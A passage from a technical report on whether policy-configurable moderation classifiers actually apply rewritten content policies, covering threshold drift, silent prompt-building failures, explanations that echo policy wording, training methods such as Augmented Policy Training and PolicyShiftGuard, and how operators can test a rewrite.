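ShieldGemma's average violation probability fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 on derogatory posts, which the exception doesn't cover. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the b-word, the probability fell by 0.05 on derogatory posts and only 0.02 on reclaimed ones, the opposite of the intended effect.

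Chance and Chang conclude that the amendment made ShieldGemma less sensitive in general and didn't help it tell the two uses apart, which is a little too strong. If the amendment had so little selective effect for two of the slurs, the overall difference must come mostly from the third, the f-word, where the exception seems to have worked roughly as intended. But an operator can't rely on an exception that works for one slur and not for another, and 100 posts per slur are too few to be sure of either result.

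General leniency can raise F1 because ShieldGemma was flagging too many reclaimed posts to begin with. These invented counts match the reported F1 scores:

| | Original policy | With the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed posts passed, of 177 | 60 | 107 |
| Derogatory posts passed, of 123 | 30 | 50 |
| F1 for reclaimed use | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Share of derogatory posts caught | 76% | 59% |

In this example, F1 rises by 0.19 while the number of derogatory posts that get through rises by two thirds. A classifier that passed every post would have an even higher F1, 0.74, because most of the posts are reclaimed. Leniency raises F1 on this dataset, so the score can't show whether the classifier applied the exception.

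A fall of 0.13 changes the verdict only for posts near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, those are the posts that originally scored between 0.5 and 0.63. A reclaimed post that started at 0.9 would still be removed after the same fall, even though the policy explicitly allows it.

Adding definitions had mixed effects on the general models. Most of the labels that Gemma 2 changed became correct. Llama 3 and WildChat, an older 7-billion-parameter model, changed labels about as often as Gemma 2, but more of their changes were wrong than right. A count of changed labels alone would have made all three models look about equally responsive.

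### The threshold no longer fits

A classifier can rank posts correctly under a new policy and still flag almost none of the violations. Suppose that under the forum's old wording, posts with links to cheating software scored 0.9. The new wording adds the phrase "discussing it is allowed", which lowers their scores to 0.45, while everything else scores 0.3 or less. AUROC is 1 because every violation still scores higher than every other post, but the classifier flags nothing because the threshold is still 0.5.

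*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* shows how large this effect can be. It tested four guard models on cases about data protection, finance and other regulated subjects, far from the harms they were built to detect. It first used the models' default thresholds, then set new ones using either ten pairs of labelled cases per domain or all the available calibration data. It did the same for a general-purpose 8-billion-parameter model acting as a judge.

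| Model | AUROC | F1, original threshold | F1, ten pairs | F1, all calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| HarmBench classifier 7B | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| General model as judge | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 |

With its original threshold, Qwen3Guard caught only 8% of violations but wrongly flagged just 0.2% of compliant cases. The problem is obvious in this test because half of the cases are violations. If only 3% were violations, as might be true of ordinary posts, a classifier with the same two rates would be 97% accurate. It would also produce very few complaints, since it would almost never block compliant posts.

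New thresholds improved every guard's F1, although two of the four remained below the 0.67 that a classifier would get by flagging everything. The judge already had a suitable threshold, and choosing a new one from ten pairs lowered its F1. Ten pairs evidently aren't always enough to choose a good threshold, so an operator who recalibrates after every edit could make a classifier less accurate.

Recalibrating the threshold can also hide a classifier's failure to apply the policy, because a classifier can reach an acceptable F1 without using the rule. Qwen3Guard never receives the rule in this test, so its F1 of 0.804 comes from recognising cases that sound like violations.

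The auditors also used their own activation probe to test how well a threshold carries over from one domain to another. They fitted the probe in one of 20 domains, set its threshold to wrongly flag 5% of compliant cases there, and applied both in another domain. The median false-alarm rate in the new domain was 7%, which many operators would accept, but in the worst 5% of pairings it was at least 26%. AUROC hardly changed, averaging 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

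Moving from health privacy to finance is a much bigger change than editing one clause, and the audit didn't test smaller edits. But the ShieldGemma result shows that adding a single statement can also shift scores. After such a shift, a threshold of 0.5 can flag different content even though the operator hasn't changed the setting.

### The policy never reaches the model

A rewrite can also fail because of an ordinary software fault. The program that builds the prompt might load an empty file, leave out a section, or cut the text to fit the model's limit, and the model would still return a verdict.

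That verdict will often be "safe", as it was when Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy. Accuracy in their test fell by 12 to 20 points, which anyone checking a benchmark full of violations would notice.

A failed rewrite would be much harder to notice on ordinary traffic. On the random Bluesky posts from ModerationBench, a classifier that passed every post would be right 97.3% of the time, while Gemma 4 with Bluesky's full policy was right about 96.6% of the time. If a rewrite made Gemma 4 pass every post, its accuracy would therefore rise slightly.

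The share of posts flagged would fall to almost zero. An operator might well notice this, but would expect a fall if the rewrite was meant to loosen the policy.

Partial loss is harder to detect. In the audit's test of Latent Policy Guard, long policies pushed out part of the conversation. Other software might cut off the end of the policy instead.

The resulting error depends on which clause is missing. If the forum adds a new ban at the end of its policy and the software cuts off that ban, the model will probably allow the newly banned posts. If the last clause is an exception, the model will keep removing posts that the exception permits. In both cases, the model still applies the rest of the policy, so most of its verdicts look normal.

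Some guards receive the full text of a policy but don't adopt it. Feng and colleagues note that Qwen3Guard-Gen accepts a policy as context but keeps its own fixed safety categories. The request succeeds and the answer has the expected format, so the operator gets no sign that the guard is still using its own categories.

A rewrite can also fail unnoticed after the model has answered. The audit gave GPT-4o one worked example and asked for verdicts on 416 combinations of rule and scenario, but couldn't parse 69 of the answers. A moderation program that treats unreadable answers as "safe" would let those cases through without review. A new policy that changes how the model phrases its answers could cause this even if the model interpreted the policy correctly.

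### The explanation follows the new wording

An operator who suspects a problem might read the model's explanations. In the reclaimed-slur study, Chance and Chang compared the explanations five models gave with and without definitions in the prompt. They used TF-IDF, the word-weighting method described earlier, to find the most characteristic terms.

The definition of reclaimed use mentioned pride, camaraderie and in-group identity, and the definition of derogatory use mentioned a low opinion. When the prompt included these definitions, all of their content words appeared among the top terms in the models' explanations, whereas none did without the definitions. The prompt also contained the unusual word "reclamatory", which became the most characteristic term in explanations of *derogatory* verdicts for the n-word and the second most characteristic for the other two slurs.

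A model can repeat a definition's words without applying the definition. It can justify either verdict by writing that a post does or doesn't express pride and camaraderie. Before the models had the definitions, their explanations more often pointed to something in the post, such as emojis, hashtags or affectionate language. With the definitions, their explanations sounded closer to the policy but gave a reviewer less to check.

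Chance and Chang acknowledge that word counts are limited evidence. The counts can't distinguish "this is reclamatory" from "this is not reclamatory", and a careful human moderator would use the policy's terms too. Some verdicts also changed, since F1 improved for several systems. So when a model's explanation repeats the policy's wording, that doesn't prove the model ignored the definitions, but it isn't evidence that the model applied them either.

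The same is true of clause numbers. Latent Policy Guard usually gave the right one, even though its verdicts hardly depended on what the clause allowed. After a rewrite, the forum could find its new terms in every explanation and the right clause in every log entry while the classifier removed almost the same posts as before.

Llama 3, WildChat and Gemma 2 gave essentially identical explanations each time they judged the same post. Getting the same reasoned answer in three runs shows that a model's output is stable, but the model could be repeating the same mistake.

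### Has this happened in practice?

There appears to be no documented case of a deployed classifier that was given a rewritten policy and silently failed to apply it. This is weak evidence about how often such failures happen, because operators rarely publish their moderation errors and can't publish the ones they haven't found.

The closest documented case involves human moderators. In 2021, the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner, overturned the removal of an Instagram post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Facebook had written guidance in 2017 that allowed people to discuss the conditions in which prisoners like him are held. According to the copy of the decision in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, Facebook failed to transfer this guidance to a new review system in 2018.

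Moderators then worked without the exception for three years. Two of them reviewed the Öcalan post, and both decided that it broke the rules. Facebook discovered the missing guidance only because the user appealed and the company had to prepare an explanation for the Board. The exception wasn't public, so other users couldn't have known that their posts were allowed. According to CYRILLA's copy, Facebook also said it couldn't determine how many posts it had removed in error.

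This resembles a policy with its last clause cut off. The moderators applied the rules they had, two reviewers agreed, and nothing in the system showed that a rule was missing. A classifier reading the same incomplete policy would probably have made the same mistake on every similar post.

Publicly reported failures of automated moderation tend to be much more visible. The OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) describes a system that mistook spreadsheets, chessboards and other grid-like images for illegal content. The OECD's *Meta AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group Suspensions Worldwide* (2025) collects press reports about thousands of groups that Facebook wrongly suspended. Meta blamed a technical error, and some reports named its AI moderation as a possible cause. Neither case is known to have involved a policy rewrite. Both came to light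 because thousands of people lost accounts or groups at once, which wouldn't happen if a classifier failed to enforce a new ban.

Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* describes a developer building a platform for trauma victims, which needed less restrictive safety filters so that people could describe sexual violence. After Google released a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer's filter settings apparently no longer had any effect. The developer noticed because the application stopped working properly. If the update had made the filters too permissive instead, the application would have kept running.

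The cause there was a new model, which can arrive at the same time as a new policy. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that moderation by commercial models can change over time without documentation, but couldn't establish whether policy changes, other updates or random variation were responsible. If a provider updates its model in the same week that the forum rewrites its policy, the forum may see removals fall and credit the new wording, even though the update caused the fall and the classifier still isn't applying the new policy.

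## Can training make classifiers follow policies they have not seen?

Training on varied policies helps small classifiers apply rules they haven't seen. In the best result so far, a small image guard followed changed rules more reliably than much larger general models. The gains depend heavily on how developers vary the policies. Most studies measured only accuracy, which can rise even when the classifier doesn't use the rule more.

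### Why varied policies should help

In ordinary training, each text has one correct verdict, so a classifier can learn to predict the verdict from the text alone. The gaming forum could prevent this by putting the question "Does the aimbot still work since the patch?" in the training data twice, labeled as a violation under the old policy and as allowed under the new one. As in the paired tests, a classifier that ignores the policy will then get one of the two wrong.

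Training usually minimises the log loss, which is $-\ln$ of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct verdict. If it ignores the policy, it gives the question the same probability $p$ of being a violation both times, and its total loss on the pair is

$$-\ln p-\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 1.39. A classifier that uses the policy can bring it close to zero.

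If every altered policy in training is stricter than the original, the classifier can learn to flag more content whenever a policy is unfamiliar, regardless of what the policy prohibits.

### Augmented Policy Training

Liu and colleagues, who had found that guards often trail general models on unfamiliar financial rules, designed Augmented Policy Training to fix this. They started with 24,096 prompts from Aegis 2.0, all labelled under the same 12 categories, and gave each prompt a second copy with an altered policy:

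1. **Guideline editing.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model, read each safe prompt and tried to change the policy so that the prompt would violate it. It could edit the most relevant definition or, if no category fitted, write a new one. It left the policy alone if the prompt was too harmless for either.
2. **Relabelling.** Where Claude had changed the policy, the copy's label became "unsafe", with the number of the violated category.
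3. **Category deletion.** For every other prompt, Liu and colleagues deleted one to five categories at random and renumbered the rest. An unsafe prompt always kept at least one category that it violated, so no verdict changed.

For example, the prompt "List of perverse words to call someone" was safe under the original policy. Claude added requests for lists of insults to the definition of harassment, which made the prompt a violation. For a question about whether it is fine to eat any animal, Claude wrote a new category on the ethical treatment of animals.

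| Change to the policy | Copies | Original verdict | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 4,788 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Edited definition | 2,964 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Deleted categories | 12,206 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Deleted categories | 4,138 | Safe | Safe |

About a third of the copies change the original verdict, always from safe to unsafe. Liu and colleagues left out changes from unsafe to safe because a prompt can violate several categories, and making it acceptable would require careful edits to all of them. The training data therefore contain no examples of a looser rule making a violation acceptable, which is what happens when the forum narrows its ban from discussion to links. Inan and colleagues did include changes in that direction when they trained Llama Guard.

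Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the combined data. The last two columns show F1 on the financial prompts in FinancialRisk.

| Model | Training | Safe or unsafe | Naming the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary fine-tuning on Aegis | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Augmented Policy Training | 0.83 | 0.39 |
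| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary fine-tuning on Aegis | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Augmented Policy Training | 0.80 | 0.34 |

The rise from 0.54 to 0.83 is large partly because the untrained Llama model flagged nearly everything, so ordinary fine-tuning is a fairer comparison. The score of 0.83 is also well above the 0.65 of the much larger Llama Guard 3 8B. The biggest improvements came on the least familiar rules. For example, the Llama model went from missing 92% of violations of the rule on impartial financial services to missing 45%.

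The Gemma results are less encouraging. The method recovered most of what ordinary fine-tuning had lost, but it didn't improve on the untrained model's safe-or-unsafe verdicts. On Do-Not-Answer, Gemma's recall was 0.57 with the method, 0.64 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.74 with no training.

FinancialRisk was also not completely new to the project. Liu and colleagues used 800 other prompts from the same collection to check their models during development, so the results may be slightly better than an operator would get with a completely new policy.

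To find out which changes helped, they trained the Llama model on different kinds of copies:

| Copies added to Aegis | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Exact duplicates | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Shuffled categories | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Deletion only | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Editing only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Deletion and editing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

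With editing alone, every altered policy in training came with the answer "unsafe". The model could therefore learn to flag a prompt whenever the policy differed from the usual Aegis list, as it always does on FinancialRisk. Deletion removes this shortcut by adding altered policies that leave the answer unchanged, including more than 4,000 for which the answer is "safe".

The editing-only model must have passed at least a third of the harmless prompts in FinancialRisk, although Liu and colleagues write that it flagged everything. The untrained model's precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.98 imply that FinancialRisk has at least 1.6 harmless prompts for every violation, and the editing-only model wrongly flagged about one harmless prompt per violation.

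The gain from the full method could come partly from the model flagging more often. The copies raise the share of unsafe examples from 51% to 67%, and the model's recall rose while its precision fell. But more frequent flagging can't easily explain why the model became much better at naming the violated category. Its score of 0.39 on that task is still too low for an operator who needs to tell users which rule they broke, and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.53. On the medical ethics dataset, the trained Llama model scored only 0.14.

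These tests paired each prompt with only one policy, so the results can't show how often the model would adjust its verdict to match an edited policy.

### DynaGuard, Latent Policy Guard and AdaGuard

Aegis has only 12 categories to vary. The developers of three policy-configurable guards trained on much larger collections of rules.

DynaGuard learned to return "pass" or "fail" for a conversation, given a list of rules. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes DynaGuard's training data as a mixture of traditional safety data and synthetic examples of policy violations.

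Li and colleagues trained Latent Policy Guard (LPG) on about 40,000 records from DynaBench, GuardSet-X and general safety datasets. For the general datasets, they rewrote each harm category as a one-sentence rule and gave each record a fresh list of four to ten rules in random order. In 30% of cases they also mixed in one or two rules from another dataset. They varied the lists so that LPG would almost never see the same one twice and so couldn't memorise it.

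However, an unsafe record always came with the rule it violated. The recipe has no step that pairs the same conversation with a policy that allows it, so LPG could often learn the verdict from the conversation alone. This may be why only 7.1% of its flags changed when an audit replaced the violated rule with one allowing the case.

LPG's training objective is designed mainly for speed. A version of the model first learns from reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, a larger general model. LPG then learns to give the same verdict after ten unwritten internal steps. A large part of the loss trains its internal state just before the verdict to match the state that follows written reasoning. Removing that part lowered accuracy on GuardSet-X by almost 20 points. Removing the ten steps lowered accuracy on the modified DynaBench from 72.2% to 68.1%. Each part of the objective deals with one policy at a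 time, so none directly rewards LPG for changing its verdict when the policy changes.

Feng and colleagues came closer to the shared idea with AdaGuard. They built 10,939 training examples, mostly from records of AI agents at work, and varied them in three ways:

- **The policy's layout.** They reordered rules, renamed them and added rules that the record didn't violate.
- **The policy's content.** They kept the record and changed a permission, condition, threshold or exception.
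- **The agent's behaviour.** They kept the policy and changed a fact in the record, such as whether the agent had authorisation or whether it refused a request.

AdaGuard first learned from labelled answers and then from reinforcement learning, in which it wrote eight answers to each example and training favoured those with the highest rewards. The reward depends on the list of violated rules. If the correct list is rules 3 and 7, the formula gives these results, apart from a small penalty for long answers:

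| AdaGuard's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rules 3 and 7 | 1.00 |
| Rules 7 and 3, in the wrong order | 0.88 |
| Rules 3, 7 and 9 | 0.50 |
| Rule 3 | 0.33 |
| No violation | −0.50 |

The reward encourages AdaGuard to find every violated rule, not just to flag the record. But the reward compares only answers for the same policy and record, so any sensitivity to changed rules has to come from the examples.

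Training on labelled answers accounts for nearly all of AdaGuard's improvement. The 8-billion-parameter version started from Qwen3Guard-Gen, a fixed-taxonomy guard that was right on 58.9% of Feng and colleagues' test set, AdaptiveSafety. Its accuracy rose to 88.4% after training on labelled answers, then to 89.5% after reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 89.3% after reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues didn't train a version without the changed policies, so it's unclear how much those policies contributed.

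The table below compares models with 4 billion parameters. Bold figures are for benchmarks whose training data the guard had learned from.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety, accuracy | DynaBench, accuracy | GuardSet-X, accuracy | PolicyGuardBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard | 67.3 | **74.2** | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| LPG | – | **73.9** | **96.9** | 77.9 |
| AdaGuard | **89.3** | 71.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B (general) | – | 56.9 | 75.6 | 53.5 |

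Each guard loses much of its advantage on other developers' data. AdaGuard beat DynaGuard by 22 points on AdaptiveSafety but did slightly worse on DynaBench. Small differences on DynaBench mean little, because Li and colleagues measured DynaGuard's accuracy on that test at 71.8% and Feng and colleagues measured it at 74.2%.

PolicyGuardBench, which covers AI agents using websites, is the best test of transfer because it was new to both LPG and DynaGuard. LPG scored 24 points higher than Qwen3-4B, the general model it was built from, which is good evidence that training on many policies helps a model follow new ones. But GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored 87.8 without any guard training.

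A classifier's score on its developer's own test can be misleading. The smallest AdaGuard, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right on 82.6% of AdaptiveSafety, its developer's test, but on only 51.4% of DynaBench, where passing everything would score 50.8%. It had apparently learned to judge policies and records like those in its training data, but not to apply rules in general.

AdaptiveSafety includes the same record under different policies, so it would suit a rule-swapping test. But Feng and colleagues' main results score each record separately, so they don't show how often AdaGuard got both versions right. Li and colleagues tested LPG on conversations from which they had removed the violated rule, but they combined these with other DynaBench conversations in a single score.

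### Image guards trained under several policies

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested what happens when an image guard is trained under only one policy. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, has about 60 unsafe images and a safe version of each, which an image editor made by changing a detail, such as replacing a weapon with a camera. People labelled every image under five policies, including one that allows everything (policy 1) and one that bans even kissing (policy 5).

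Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that can read images, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The scores are accuracy for policy 1, which has no violations, and F1 for the others.

| Training | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
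| Reinforcement learning on policy 1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuning on policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on policy 5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Fine-tuning on policy 1 taught the model to call every image safe, since "safe" was always the right answer in training. Piao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reduces this overfitting. But reinforcement learning on policy 1 barely improved the policy 1 score, so the model may have kept its other abilities mainly because it learned so little. Fine-tuning on policy 5 lowered the scores on policies 1 and 2 by only 6.8 and 1.4 points, though Piao and colleagues describe these drops as severe.

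SafeGuard-VL, the guard from the SafeEditBench paper, was trained by reinforcement learning, with a policy in the prompt and a reward for the right label. Its best version averaged 49.4 across the five policies, compared with 48.7 for the untrained model, which is no real improvement on so few images. Under policy 1, it flagged 46% of the images even though the policy allows them all. SafeEditBench changes the policy while holding the images fixed, but its scores are averages for each policy, so they don't show how often a model correctly changed its verdict on an image.

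Song and colleagues measured exactly that with their paired score, and designed PolicyShiftGuard to improve it. Training has two stages. In the first, the guard sees images with a set of seven policies, one for each type of risk, such as nudity or privacy. The order and numbering of the policies change at random so that the guard can't rely on their position. In the second, it sees the same image under one policy that blocks it and one that allows it. An extra loss then compares the guard's scores for "unsafe" in the two cases:

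$$L_{\text{pair}}=\max\bigl(0,\;m-[s_{\text{block}}-s_{\text{allow}}]\bigr)$$

The loss is zero only if the score under the blocking policy exceeds the score under the other policy by at least the margin $m$. Suppose $m$ is 1 and a guard that ignores the policy scores an image 3 under both policies. The loss is then 1. If the guard instead scored the image 3 under the blocking policy and 1.5 under the other, the loss would be zero. Other parts of the objective make sure the scores also lead to the right verdicts.

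Song and colleagues tested PolicyShiftGuard on 16 policies from the families used in training and 12 held-out policies. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version, which they built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The F1 column averages both groups of policies.

| Training | Paired score, held-out policies | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| First stage, without random order and numbering | 67.2 | 65.7 |
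| First stage | 57.5 | 72.9 |
| Both stages, without the pair loss | – | 59.2 |
| Both stages | 70.4 | 76.9 |

PolicyShiftGuard had a higher paired score on held-out policies than Gemini 3 Flash, the best general model in the test, which scored 55.9. This is the strongest evidence that training can make a classifier follow rules it hasn't seen. But Gemini was right more often on individual held-out prompts (78.3% against 69.9%). The two measures can rank the models differently because the paired score uses only images whose correct verdict changes.

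The table only partly supports Song and colleagues' conclusion that the matched pairs are essential. Varying the policies seems to matter more than how they are paired. Simple fine-tuning on images with varied policies raised the paired score from zero to 67.2, and the full method added only 3.2 points more. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the second stage slightly lowered the score on held-out policies, from 52.2 to 50.5.

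In the row without the pair loss, average F1 fell well below the first stage's, even though the second stage trained the guard on the same images with opposite verdicts. This also shows a limit of the argument from log loss. A guard must use the policy to get both verdicts right, but what it learns may not work on other policies.

The held-out policies cover the same seven types of risk as the training policies, in much the same style. SafeEditBench is a harder test of transfer because a different team wrote its policies. PolicyShiftGuard scored 61.7 on it, 13 points higher than the untrained model. An operator could therefore expect training to help somewhat with its own policies, but probably less than on Song and colleagues' benchmark.

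Training the guard to write out its reasoning made it worse. The 7-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 64.6 with reasoning and 76.9 without. Reasoning had helped untrained models on the same benchmark, so it may be most useful when a model hasn't learned the task directly.

### Training a new classifier for each rule

An operator could train a new classifier whenever a rule changes, so that no classifier has to apply a policy it has not seen. Mazza and Levi's system, BARRED, avoids the usual cost of labelling by generating the training examples from a description of the rule and a few unlabelled texts.

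A language model first lists the ways cases under the rule can differ. For the forum, these might include whether a post contains a full link or only the name of a website. The model then picks one variation and a target verdict, and writes a borderline case to match. An "advocate" then argues for the target verdict in a debate, and two judges independently decide whether they agree, with up to two rounds of discussion. The system keeps the case if both judges accept the verdict. Otherwise, the model rewrites the case using their objections and tries again. It discards the case after too many failures.

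One of Mazza and Levi's rules required a chatbot to give a special reply if a user sent the same message three times. The model wrote a conversation with three questions about how the number of bets affects a payout and labelled it as having no such repetition. One judge objected that the three were really the same question in different words. The model then replaced one with a question about cashing out early, which made the label clearer.

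Mazza and Levi used GPT-5-mini to generate 1,000 cases for each of four rules, then trained smaller models on those cases. The table shows accuracy on the test cases that people wrote or selected.

| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Agent's plan | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, rule in prompt | 48% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, BARRED | 93% | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, BARRED | 92% | 80% | 87% | 79% |
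| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini, rule in prompt | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |

BARRED turned a 14-billion-parameter model that was close to guessing on three of the four rules into a good classifier for all four. The 3-billion-parameter model did at least as well as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, although the privacy test has only 112 cases, so a three-point lead there could be chance. GPT-5-mini matched or slightly beat the 14-billion-parameter model on three rules, although Mazza and Levi write that the 14-billion-parameter model surpasses frontier models. The main benefit is getting similar accuracy from a smaller model.

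In a separate comparison, accuracy was 85% with the debate, but only 58% when the classifier trained on unchecked cases and 53% when a single model checked its own work.

Mazza and Levi didn't swap any rules. With BARRED, the equivalent test would be to rewrite a rule, train a second classifier and compare the two on the cases affected by the change. Unlike a guard with an edited prompt, the second classifier couldn't reuse verdicts learned under the old rule. But if the model that wrote and judged its training cases misread the new rule, the classifier would learn the same mistake. For example, if GPT-5-mini treated naming a website as linking to it, the forum's classifier would too.

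### Changing past decisions instead of the wording

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each new post with a library of past cases, or precedents, and adopts the most common label among similar ones. The system doesn't read the policy, so an operator changes the policy by changing the labels in the library.

NoteCap, a model trained on 100,000 annotated posts, first summarizes the new post by its key quotations, main claim, topic, subtopic, and type of expression. The system turns this summary into a vector and finds the closest precedents (16 in Lu and colleagues' tests). Each precedent has its own similarity threshold, and the system counts its vote only if the new post meets that threshold. If the post meets none of the thresholds, the system sends it to a human reviewer.

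Suppose ten precedents qualify to vote on the forum's question about the aimbot. Seven are discussions of cheating software that moderators removed under the old policy, and three are harmless questions about patches, so the vote is seven to three for removal. When the forum starts allowing such discussions, it relabels the seven, and the next vote is ten to zero for keeping the post.

Lu and colleagues at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, tested the system on 50,000 posts from the network. The posts were sorted into four levels of risk for hostility between men and women. A policy change altered the labels of 10,000 posts, so the benchmark tests the same content under two policies. Across both policies, the highest precision for any risk level was 86.8%, and the highest recall was 90.1%. Because four fifths of the posts kept their old labels, accuracy on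 the 10,000 changed posts alone would be a much better measure of how well the system adapts.

Under CaseLaw, only the people who relabel the precedents can misread a new policy. CaseLaw also depends on summaries that keep the details needed to apply the new rule. If NoteCap's summaries left out links, the forum's precedents with and without links would look alike, and relabelling wouldn't separate them. The system couldn't enforce a ban on something new, such as reloading macros, until it had precedents about macros.

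### Cost and delay

The methods mainly differ in the work that each rule change requires:

| Method | Work after a rule change | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B | Edit the prompt | 0.23 seconds |
| LPG | Edit the prompt | 0.75 seconds |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | Edit the prompt | 0.16 seconds (images) |
| BARRED | Generate about 1,000 cases and train again | Not measured |
| CaseLaw | Relabel precedents and check their thresholds | Summary and search for every post |

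For comparison, Qwen3-4B took an average of 8.4 seconds with written reasoning in the same tests as DynaGuard and LPG, and Gemini 3 Flash took about 6 seconds per image. The trained guards are therefore fast enough to check posts before publication, and their initial training doesn't have to be repeated for each later policy.

BARRED needs several thousand calls to a language model for each new rule, because every case requires a writer, an advocate and two judges. This could be worthwhile for a rule that changes once a year and covers millions of posts, but it would be a poor fit for a forum that changes its rules every week or has dozens of rules, each needing its own classifier.

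CaseLaw avoids retraining but may need a lot of human work. Lu and colleagues' library has 40,000 precedents. If a policy change affected a fifth of them, as it did in their benchmark, moderators would need to correct 8,000 labels. They could use a language model to suggest the new labels, but that model would have to apply the new policy correctly.

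## How can an operator test a rewritten policy before using it?

An operator can test most rewrites with a few hundred labelled posts, if many of them are posts whose correct label changes under the new policy. Results for stricter and looser clauses need to be measured separately, because a classifier can follow one and ignore the other. Editing the prompt takes a minute, but *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that how quickly a platform can change its rules depends on writing, evaluations and trials.

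### List the changes and collect cases

Suppose the gaming forum makes this rewrite (the forum's numbers are all invented):

- **Old policy:** Posts must not discuss cheating software. Macros do not count as cheating software.
- **New policy:** Posts must not link to cheating software; discussing it is allowed. Macros that reload a weapon count as cheating software.

Let $C$ mean that a post discusses cheating software other than macros, $M$ that it discusses a reload macro, and $L$ that it links to whatever it discusses. The two policies are then

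$$V_{\text{old}}=C,\qquad V_{\text{new}}=L\land(C\lor M)$$

This changes the label of two kinds of post. Posts with $C\land\lnot L$, such as a question about whether an aimbot still works, used to be violations and are now allowed. Posts with $\lnot C\land M\land L$, which link to a reload macro, used to be allowed and are now violations.

It is harder to list every change in a longer rewrite. *SingGuard* (2026) edits rules while training a policy-configurable guard, and its types of edit can serve as a checklist. The edits widen a rule's scope, add exemptions, move a category's boundary, change what evidence or intent a rule requires, or change which rule has priority. An operator can compare the old and new texts for each of these. For example, changing "link to" to "knowingly link to" adds an intent requirement, and the cases it affects are easy to overlook.

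The forum will find the two kinds of changed case in different places. The removal log already contains many discussions of cheating software. Links to reload macros stayed up, so the forum has to search for them among ordinary posts. A search for "macro" will miss posts that use slang, so moderators should also write some cases themselves.

The test also needs controls, which are posts whose correct verdict stays the same. The most useful controls are close to the changed rules. "Are reload macros worth the trouble?" is allowed under both policies, but a classifier that reacts to the word "macro" might start flagging it. *Jev-Guard* used six changed cases and six controls for each of five kinds of rule. Grouping the cases by rule showed that one of the model's outputs did not reflect a cut in the data-retention limit from 90 days to 30.

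*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) describes a tool that collects test cases while the user edits a prompt. The tool proposes inputs that the current prompt leaves ambiguous. The user marks wrong answers and explains what is wrong, and the tool then generates similar cases to label. Every labelled case stays in the test set, so the user can check each later edit against earlier failures. In a study with 16 people, participants wrote more specific instructions, built larger test sets and got model behaviour closer to what they wanted with this tool than with a baseline tool. But a test set built from failures contains unusually hard cases, so the error rate on it will probably be higher than on ordinary posts.

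### Label the cases under the new text

At least two people should label each post using only the new policy, without seeing each other's labels or the classifier's. If they disagree, the policy may be unclear, and the forum can't yet blame the classifier for a wrong label. A Learning Day's *Product Policy and the Two Gates* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, makes this the first of two checks on a policy. It recommends that the policy's author settle the disagreements and record a reason for each label.

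The forum's two moderators label 240 posts and disagree on 17. Eleven of the 17 contain no link but tell readers what to type into a search engine to find a download. The forum decides to count such directions as links, adds a sentence saying so to the new policy, and relabels the 11 posts. The other six disagreements are careless mistakes. If the forum hadn't compared the moderators' labels, it might have counted up to 11 reasonable verdicts as the classifier's errors.

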